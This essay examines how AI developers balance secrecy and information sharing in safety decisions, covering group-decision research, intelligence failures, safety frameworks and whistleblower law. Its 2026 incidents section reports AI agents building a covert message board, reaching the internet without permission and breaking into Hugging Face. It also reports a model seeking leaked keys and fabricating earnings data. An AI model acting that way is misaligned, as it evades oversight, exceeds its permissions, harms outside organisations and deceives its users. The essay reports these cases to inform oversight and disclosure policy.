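Supporters of Open Strategy report good results. McKinsey Quarterly describes how HCL, an Indian technology company, had 300 managers post their business plans in 2009 and invited more than 8,000 employees to comment. An executive credited the process with a fivefold increase in sales to one important client over two years. Kurt Matzler, one of the researchers on the Austrian case, told scilog, an Austrian Science Fund magazine, that openness significantly improved the quality of strategy and the speed of making it. He based this on 30 case studies and a survey of about 200 companies.

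These reports are weak evidence. Sales to a client can rise for many reasons, and the executive who credits a new process may have helped to introduce it. Companies that open their strategy may also have already differed from others, for example by having better managers or a workforce more willing to speak up. A convincing test would compare similar plans with and without wider review and judge them by a standard set beforehand.

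Few researchers have tested the effects of making strategy openly. Sunner and Ates (2019) narrowed 1,768 search results to 53 publications on Open Strategy and found that most were conceptual. Matzler and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the effect on the quality of strategy remained to be studied, and Ruysschaert (2024) still considered it an open question which kinds of inclusion produce the results companies want. An experiment in Brielmaier's dissertation found that managers changed their strategic preferences after seeing discussions of strategy on social media. Outsiders can therefore influence a company without access to its secrets, but the experiment does not show that their influence is beneficial.

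The cases also provide little evidence about leaks. A bank's standards for polite service are not sensitive, and Wikimedia wanted its plans to be public. Matzler and colleagues list the protection of critical knowledge as a problem that researchers have yet to solve. Companies probably open the parts of their strategy that would do them the least harm if leaked, so the lack of disasters in these studies is almost no evidence of what would happen if a developer circulated the design of its next training run.

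Developers also cannot expect the same kind of participants. Wikimedia's volunteers could leave without losing anything, while AI researchers have salaries and shares that depend on the company's success. The researchers' expertise could make them much better at finding flaws than the average employee in these studies, but they also have more to lose by pointing out those flaws.

### When each person knows only part of the answer

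Experiments on group decisions provide better evidence about quality. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, which introduced what researchers now call the hidden-profile task. The experimenter divides information among group members so that each member's share points to the wrong answer, but the full set points to the right one.

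Suppose three people must decide whether to release an AI model or delay it. There are four reasons to release it and six to delay, all equally important. Everyone knows the four reasons to release, but each person knows only two of the reasons to delay, and no two people know the same ones. Each person therefore sees more reasons to release and favours it, although the group together knows more reasons to delay.

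Talking may not correct the mistake, because reasons that everyone knows are more likely to come up. If each of the three people has a 50% chance of mentioning any reason they know, a reason that all three know comes up 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), compared with 50% for a reason that only one person knows.

| | Reasons to release | Reasons to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Known to each person | 4 | 2 |
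| Known to the group | 4 | 6 |
| Expected to come up in discussion | 3.5 | 3 |

On average, the discussion still favours release. Adding people does not help if they bring no new information. If six people all know the reasons to release and each knows one reason to delay, they will mention an average of 3.9 reasons to release and 3 to delay. People who agree at the start also have little incentive to keep looking, so real groups may stop talking before anyone mentions the remaining reasons.

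In the original experiment, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good qualities and four bad ones. When every student had all the information, 83% of the groups chose this candidate. In another condition, each student saw all four bad qualities but only two of the eight good ones, and 24% of the groups chose this candidate.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. They also mentioned more of the information that everyone knew than of the information that only one member had. The difference was two standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Groups that brought out more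 of their members' unique information made better decisions. It made no difference whether they talked in person or by computer.

A strict need-to-know rule creates the conditions for a hidden profile. For example, the cybersecurity team learns about one fault in a model, the alignment team learns about another, and everyone hears about the launch date and the expected revenue. Each team may reasonably think the fault it knows about is too small to justify a delay. Neither can tell that the two faults together do justify one, because the rule stops people from learning what their colleagues know.

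The eightfold difference does not mean that need-to-know rules make companies eight times more likely to make the wrong decision. The experimenters deliberately built tasks in which the unshared facts reversed the answer, whereas in many real decisions the facts that everyone knows already point to the right answer. Many participants were also students with no stake in the result, and it is unclear whether professionals who wanted a launch to go ahead would do better or worse.

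The experiments support giving full information to the people who make the decision, usually a group of three to six, but provide no evidence for giving it to a thousand others. A developer could therefore keep strict limits on access to model weights and algorithmic secrets while ensuring that one small group sees every significant safety finding. When Anthropic's specialists reviewed Mythos Preview and sent research leaders a single recommendation, the leaders relied on the specialists having pooled what they knew. Leaders in that position can ask each specialist to list facts the others may not know, before anyone says which decision they favour.

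Developers can also choose people who disagree. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision in which members had to pool their information to identify the best candidate. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found that candidate. Groups whose members disagreed at the start did better, even when none of them initially favoured the right one, partly because they discussed the choice more intensively. This gives developers a reason to include someone sceptical of a launch, even if the sceptic turns out to be wrong.

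### US intelligence before and after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, followed a failure of this kind on a much larger scale. The 9/11 Commission, set up by the US government to investigate the attacks, described in its 2004 report how agencies had held separate pieces of information about the plot. By early 2000, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) knew that one future hijacker had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not have them put on a watchlist until late August 2001. In July, an agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in Phoenix had warned about extremists at flight schools. FBI agents in Minneapolis had not seen that warning when they arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an extremist who was taking flying lessons, in August.

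The Commission blamed the agencies' rules and incentives for the failure to share this information, since officials risked punishment for sharing too much but gained little by sharing. It did not say that sharing the information would certainly have stopped the attacks. It recommended that agencies balance the need to know with a need to share. In 2004, Congress passed a law that created a director of national intelligence and required agencies to build systems for sharing information about terrorism.

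The State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on SIPRNet, a Defense Department network for information classified up to secret. The network had several hundred thousand users. One was Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, who copied 251,287 cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. About half of the cables were unclassified, 6% were secret and none were top secret. WikiLeaks and several newspapers began publishing them in November 2010. The newspapers removed the names of people who might be in danger, but the complete archive, including the names, became public in September 2011.

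Sharing on this scale makes a leak very likely even if almost everyone is trustworthy. If each of 500,000 people has a one in 100,000 chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. The simple model assumed that a leaker would reveal a single plan, but Manning could copy a whole library of cables. Most had nothing to do with an analyst's work in Iraq, so the government could have given analysts access to far fewer without weakening their search for threats.

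After the leak, the State Department cut SIPRNet's access to its database of cables, and the Defense Department disabled copying to removable media on most of its classified computers. In October 2011, President Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes to detect insider threats and created a committee to oversee both information sharing and security. The government still aimed to share information, but concentrated on limiting how much any one person could take unnoticed. These measures did not stop Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, from taking a large collection of the agency's documents in 2013.

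The cables leaked in 2010 were among the government's less sensitive secrets, and Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, called the consequences for US foreign policy "fairly modest". The theft of a model's weights could do much more harm, and the developer could not undo it by changing its rules afterwards. Comparing the deaths in 2001 with the embarrassment in 2010 therefore does not show that secrecy is the worse mistake.

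AI developers can copy the later arrangement more easily than the earlier ones. They can let staff search for safety findings across teams while limiting bulk downloads and recording who opens what. They can also hold managers responsible both for leaks and for warnings that never reached the right person, which would correct the incentive the Commission criticised.

A developer has far fewer employees than SIPRNet had users, but its smaller size may protect it less than expected. If each person in a company of 3,000 had a one in 100,000 chance of leaking, the chance that anyone would leak would be only 3%. If each person's chance were one in 1,000, it would be 95%. OpenAI dismissed three employees in a single month for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which makes the higher individual rate more plausible. A developer that sends a strategy document to its whole staff should write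 it assuming that rivals and journalists will read it too.

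## What the companies' published safety documents say about who decides

If an AI developer wants one small group to see every significant safety finding, it has to decide who belongs to the group and what authority the group has. Developers do this in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks, so companies have a reason to word them carefully.

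### Who approves

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then inform the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. This extra check is sensible because a company with one careless competitor could use the argument to excuse almost anything.

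OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the company's own approach to severe risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends the safeguards a model needs before deployment, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt a release.

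| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the case | Specialists on the staff | Safety Advisory Group |
| Approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership |
| Can block or reverse | Board and trust, if the case relies on marginal risk | The board |
| Part played by outsiders | Usually comment on risk reports; must review a few | Advise if the company asks |
| What staff see | Full risk report for at least 200, a lightly redacted one for those with ordinary clearance | A summary of test results and advice, on request |
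| What the public sees | Redacted risk reports, system cards | System cards and other model reports |

Under the companies' published policies, OpenAI's board has more power over deployments than Anthropic's, but Anthropic's directors receive more of the evidence without having to ask for it. Anthropic's policy gives directors no procedure for overturning an ordinary decision, though they could always replace the chief executive. OpenAI's committee can request reports from the company's leadership, but it has to know which reports to request.

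The other large developers also kept these decisions in-house in the frameworks they published in 2025, and none of the four gave ordinary staff or outsiders a vote. Google DeepMind left approval to internal bodies such as its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, Meta to a leadership team, and Microsoft to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates. xAI planned to make someone inside the company responsible for each main risk.

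### One decision at Anthropic

When Anthropic's staff already use a powerful new model, the company writes a risk report to justify continuing. Specialists below executive level assess the model and draft the report. The company then asks other employees, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft with these comments. After approving it, they send the report, their decision and the employees' comments to the Board and the trust.

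An objection is more likely to be preserved when the comments are sent with the report than it was at Wikimedia, where officials and consultants condensed what volunteers had written. A director can see that a specialist disagreed and why, but only after the decision, when acting on the objection would mean stopping something already under way.

At least 200 Anthropic employees then get the full report, and everyone with ordinary clearance gets a lightly redacted version. Until July 2026, the company had promised the full report to everyone with ordinary clearance. It explained that some information matters to the risk assessment but is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. If each reader had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking, cutting the readership from 3,000 to 200 would cut the chance of a leak from 95% to 18%. Two hundred readers should still be plenty to find a flaw,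 as long as they don't all come from the teams that wrote the report, but the policy lets the company choose who they are.

The public gets a redacted version of the report. Anthropic must disclose each redaction and tries to give a short reason for it. The company may also have to show the full report to an outside reviewer within a week of sending it to the Board, and ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

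Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if two conditions are met. First, the report must cover a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Second, the public version must be so heavily redacted that an outside safety researcher couldn't judge the company's conclusions from it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in other cases. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before the Board sees a report, so that directors would have an independent opinion as well as the company's own.

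Ordinarily, many people outside the executive group see the evidence, but none of them has to agree before the company acts. The report may also come after the decision, because Anthropic publishes one every three to six months rather than with each release and may start using a model internally between reports. The next report must then cover how the company made that decision and whether it still seems reasonable.

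### Announcing a strategy or asking about it first

Anthropic had already paused the general release of new frontier models when Amodei published his November 2026 essay on slowing down AI development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Outsiders had no chance to influence the pause. Other parts of the essay were still open to argument, including what Amodei called an early outline of legislation. The outline covered risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff), limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and rules on the overall pace of development.

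Announcing a decision after it is made can still affect what other companies do. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and it is more plausible for practices that recruits like and rivals can copy easily than for a delay, which gives rivals a chance to catch up.

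Anthropic has sometimes announced a plan before settling it. In a roadmap dated 19 October 2026, it promised a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). This gave outsiders almost three months to send the company their views, although publishing a deadline doesn't oblige Anthropic to consider them.

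Changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy follow a more closed procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the Board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to allow time for comment beforehand. After readers found two unclear passages in the February 2026 version, Anthropic revised the wording in April to clarify how it would measure a speed-up in AI progress and to confirm that it could pause development even when the policy didn't require it.

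The February version had made a much larger change. Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Many people would dispute that, and Anthropic could have published a draft for them to criticize before it adopted the change. This would have carried little security risk, because a policy on when to pause contains few technical secrets.

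### What a score for a framework can measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and the paper gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

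Risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, had the widest gap between best and typical practice. A company that combined the best parts of each framework would score 75%, while the median score was 20%. Most of the 12 companies had no dedicated risk executive, and seven scored zero for internal audit. It was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance arrangements from other industries, but still have to invent some of the methods for measuring AI risks.

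Microsoft received 75% for speak-up culture and 58% for transparency. Its 2025 framework let employees report concerns anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation. The scoring credits such a promise even if no employee has relied on it, but gives no credit for a practice the company hasn't written down, such as engineers routinely arguing with the chief executive. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may not match written commitments, that they scored whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was, and that their scoring involved judgement.

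The law may make the scores even less reliable as a guide to conduct, because a low score could reflect legal caution instead of carelessness. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to write "may consider" in place of "will", even about steps the company intends to take. The researchers found that most companies used this kind of language about major steps such as pausing development.

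A published framework can also go out of date. OpenAI's governance framework lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it, but the company disbanded its Preparedness team in August 2026, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The job may have outlasted the team, and other staff may do the work, but the framework doesn't show whether either is true. The scores date from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and then amended it four times. Anthropic publishes a log of changes, so outsiders can at least see when it narrowed the readership of its risk reports. Stelling and colleagues found that some other companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

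### Models that only the company uses

Fewer people can check a decision to use a model internally, because no customer or independent researcher has the model to test. The frameworks are also less demanding about internal use. OpenAI's governance framework covers models the company deploys externally, and internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around the company's oversight. Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025 to the large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed in public, so its staff may have used the model for weeks before the analysis appears.

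Charnock and colleagues note that neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice for AI developers specifies what a company should disclose about internal use. They propose a list of questions about what internal models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards it applies and how it governs their use. Several of the questions bear directly on who could catch a mistake:

- Roughly how many employees can use the model, and how senior are they?
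- Which uses does the company prohibit?
- What share of changes to the training process for its best models does a human expert review?
- Does the model usually work for minutes, hours or days without human direction?
- Has the company tried to get a model to fool its monitors?

The answers would be more informative together than separately. A model that works for days at a time while experts review few of its changes could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. If only a dozen executives can use it, nobody else would be there to notice if they misused it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Companies could tell regulators immediately how an internal model relates to the public ones, and tell the public after a short delay. They could publish rounded or relative figures for the computing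 power they devote to internal work, to avoid revealing the exact amount.

The proposal would also help insiders, since board members and safety staff may know little about how other teams use a model. But it remains a proposal, and no company has shown that the answers would change anyone's decisions.

For AI that can do most AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers prevent even the insiders with the greatest access, including the chief executive, from getting round the rules on internal use. Such controls would restrict executives, whereas compartmentalisation usually protects their secrets from everyone else. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other developers don't.

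### The incidents of 2026

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a model that the company never meant to release caused its most severe incident of this kind. In May, while OpenAI was training them, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) found a way to use an internal software store as a message board. They also used the store to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team saw some of this in late May. The people who responded to a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, so they fixed the store and restarted the company's cybersecurity tests.

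By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the message board. Over the next few days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. This was a hidden profile in practice, because one team had seen a warning sign that the people deciding whether to restart the tests didn't know about. They might have restarted the tests even if they had known, but OpenAI accepts that some early signs should have led to a faster response.

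Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its investigators connected it to the break-in the next day, and the company announced its role on 21 July. The announcement came quickly after the investigators understood what had happened, but slowly given when a team first saw agents on the internet. OpenAI has since tightened its rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, the staff on call now decide whether to pause the activity, a decision that previously belonged to the company's leaders, and they are expected to pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

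OpenAI has a weaker excuse for not disclosing a second episode. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, while Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, wrote that the company had reportedly known for months.

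OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in had security consequences for another organisation, while the wiki posts had looked like a research finding. It added that the field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company had signed the EU's code of practice, which gives it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code may not have applied to posts on a dormant wiki, and reports under it go to regulators rather than the public. But the wiki also belonged to someone else, so the distinction between the two cases is less clear than OpenAI suggests.

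On 16 September, OpenAI announced voluntary disclosure targets and described six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In one, a model looked for other people's leaked access keys and then invented earnings data when it couldn't retrieve the real figures. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which will usually involve other organisations, take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision to withhold a case can appeal to senior leaders.

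Outsiders can hold OpenAI to the targets, but the company still chooses which track a case goes on. The Hugging Face incident would almost certainly have gone on the slowest track. The people whose reputations a disclosure could damage most have the final say on appeals, and no outsider takes part.

OpenAI reserves the right to delay disclosing details for legal and security reasons, or because it has agreed to give another organisation time to fix a flaw. Such delays can be justified. The agents in July exploited previously unknown flaws in software that other companies also use, and a full account published before the repairs would have shown attackers how to do the same. A short notice that agents had broken out of a test and reached outside systems would have helped attackers much less. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI may issue such a notice while it is still investigating. The security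 argument is weak for the wiki, because the posts were already on a public website and the outside researchers could reconstruct deleted pages from its edit history.

According to Nolan, OpenAI announced around the start of October that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to misaligned activity by its agents, which had targeted the Australian government for a second time. Warning the affected organisations directly lets them check their systems and fix any flaws before an attacker can read about them. The organisations can also compare OpenAI's public statements with their own records.

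## What contracts, company policies and the law let employees disclose

Employees who think their company has withheld an important warning may want to become whistleblowers, insiders who report suspected wrongdoing or danger. How well they are protected depends mostly on whom they tell. AI developers' confidentiality agreements cover almost everything employees learn at work, and almost everywhere in the United States, a company can dismiss people for any reason that no law forbids. Whistleblower laws make exceptions, but only for disclosing certain kinds of information to certain recipients.

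### OpenAI's old exit terms

Until 2024, OpenAI discouraged former staff from criticising it even if they revealed no secrets. New employees agreed to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose equity they had already earned. A general release is usually a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's also included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company and to keep that promise secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI said it would let people keep their equity and released most former staff from the non-disparagement promise.

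In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, about OpenAI's contracts. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that the company could penalise workers for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to government whistleblower payments.

OpenAI described its newer terms in the Future of Life Institute's survey of developers, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Its confidentiality clauses can still restrict public statements, but not reports inside the company or to regulators. It uses non-disparagement clauses only where both sides promise not to criticise each other. Anthropic may also offer agreements with such a clause, but promises that the clause won't stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that it exists.

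Most former employees of the two companies can therefore say publicly that a model's safeguards are inadequate. They may struggle to prove it, because OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected reports.

### What the reporting policies promise

OpenAI first published a reporting policy in October 2024 and expanded it from three pages to 13 in January 2026. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, called the new version the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. Anthropic had published a narrower policy in December 2025, on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). When AIWI made its assessment, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published theirs. Much of the table therefore rests on what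 companies told the Future of Life Institute, which outsiders cannot easily check.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Staff and, apparently, research partners | Current and former employees, contractors, suppliers and research partners | Employees |
| Does danger count if no law is broken? | Yes | Yes, but the anonymous channel is for breaches of the RSP | Yes | Its survey answer lists only lawbreaking |
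| Anonymous reports | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes | Yes | Yes, with no technical protection specified |
| Who handles reports | Compliance team, with specialists | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Whistleblowing staff, including AI experts | Legal, human resources or a manager |
| Retaliation | Forbidden, with discipline for offenders | Forbidden, with discipline and a procedure for investigating claims | Forbidden, with discipline and a procedure for investigating claims | Forbidden, without details |

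OpenAI accepts any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. It handles these concerns less formally than reports of misconduct, which go to investigators. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the Compliance team and relevant specialists check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may escalate the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it.

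AIWI praised the deadlines, but they appear only in the procedure for misconduct. The difference makes some sense, since a compliance officer can't easily judge whether a safeguard is strong enough. But a review of who made a decision will do little for a researcher who accepts that the right people made it and thinks they were mistaken.

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists three reporting channels for staff: an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's services, a forum for general safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of the RSP. A researcher whose concern falls outside the RSP may therefore have to raise it under their own name. Anthropic gives its Board more information about possible RSP breaches than OpenAI promises its directors about similar concerns. The Board receives quarterly updates on all reports of possible breaches, and prompt notice of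 any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

When AIWI reviewed Anthropic's whistleblowing policy (*Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025), reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer went to the company's president. The July 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy requires at least one recipient of such a report to be a Board member, but that person may not be independent, because a director can also be an executive.

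Companies' survey answers can make their policies look more protective than they are. The Future of Life Institute asked whether companies protect staff who go to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the answer for full protection. OpenAI added that its policy specifically protects reports to agencies that enforce the law, a much narrower promise. OpenAI's policy gives media leaks as an example of misconduct, and mentions protected public disclosure only in an appendix on European law. An OpenAI employee who relied on the survey answer and called a journalist could lose their job.

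Even the written promises may be hard to enforce. AIWI warns that a company's policy generally gives employees no legal right unless the policy says it does, and that standard American employment contracts leave managers free to dismiss people. The policies are still evidence of what a company considers acceptable, and a company that openly broke its own policy would probably find it harder to recruit.

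### Whether staff know and trust the channels

Researchers have little good evidence on this. AIWI and its allies interviewed current and former insiders for *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign for developers to publish their policies. They report that many interviewees did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using them. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity probably trust their employer less than their colleagues do, so the interviews don't show how common this distrust is.

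AIWI has since designed an anonymous online survey with Coventry University, open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. To screen out impostors, the survey tracks how respondents were recruited and includes questions that only insiders would find trivial. AIWI has promised a report but has not yet released results or a sample size. Because respondents choose to take part, the survey may attract people with a grievance and miss those too frightened to answer. The companies could reduce this bias by having an outside body survey a random sample of their staff.

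Figures from finance suggest that employees have some reason to be cautious about reporting internally. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first. But AIWI also reports that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had gone to their company first, so internal reporters would make up most retaliation cases even if reporting internally carried no extra risk. The two percentages also describe different groups, and a company can't punish someone for going to a regulator if it doesn't know they did.

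According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI said an AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign in which AIWI asked employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels.

### Which reports the law protects

Whistleblowers can reveal more than developers choose to publish, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested. But most American whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in a 2024 open letter.

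California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who disclose dangers, even some that break no law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that it applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

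These employees can report the danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. A company can't use a confidentiality agreement to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to officers and directors every quarter. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy met the core requirements but did not mention the monthly updates or quarterly reports, though the company may provide them in practice.

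*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who could use the law and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Limiting protection to staff with safety duties is a serious weakness, because an engineer on a product team may be the only person to notice a flaw. Anthropic's wider staff, for example, encountered faults in Mythos Preview that its specialists had missed. OpenAI's policy doesn't restrict its anonymous channel to safety staff, but the company could change that.

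Employees covered by SB 53 can also report violations of the law itself, however small the danger, including a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. Vague wording in a framework, such as "may consider", makes such a failure harder to show, which weakens employees' protection and reduces the company's legal risk.

California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, including those outside safety teams, who reasonably suspect a breach of any law or regulation. They can report it to a government agency, a superior or a colleague who can investigate. The law doesn't protect warnings about dangers that break no law, and an exception lets companies act against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets.

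The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 partly fills that gap. It gives people immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A company that doesn't mention the immunity in its confidentiality agreements can't claim punitive damages or legal fees from an employee it sues under the act. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, sees whistleblowing as a way to hold companies accountable when trade secrecy keeps outsiders from examining their algorithms. But the immunity applies only to reports of suspected lawbreaking, and it doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or nonprofits.

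Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees nationwide who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal employees have had protection under this standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't required an imminent catastrophe. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The amendment was still pending in August. If it passed, staff could report much smaller dangers than SB 53 covers, but only inside the company or to the government.

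European law protects disclosure to a wider range of recipients. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the EU AI Act. It protects reports within a company or to the authorities, and sometimes public disclosure. An employee can go public if the authorities take no appropriate action in time (usually three months), if the danger to the public is imminent, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The European Commission's AI Office launched an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. A researcher in San Francisco could use the tool to send a tip, but probably couldn't rely on European employment protection.

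The directive covers breaches of law rather than danger in general. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an inadequate safeguard may be illegal in the EU, and therefore covered, even if it is legal in California. British law, which applies to Google DeepMind's London staff, also protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if no law has been broken.

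### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic is now a listed company, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers its staff. The act protects employees who report suspected securities fraud and certain other frauds to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. It also requires the board's audit committee to accept confidential, anonymous complaints about accounting, and lets employees take retaliation claims to court even if they had agreed to private arbitration.

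These rules don't cover safety directly, but they cover what a company tells its investors about safety. If Anthropic assured shareholders that its safeguards reliably blocked help with biological weapons, and a researcher had evidence that executives knew otherwise, the researcher could report suspected fraud. If the company had instead warned investors that the safeguards might fail, the researcher would have no fraud to report. Lawyers for listed companies tend to add many warnings of this kind.

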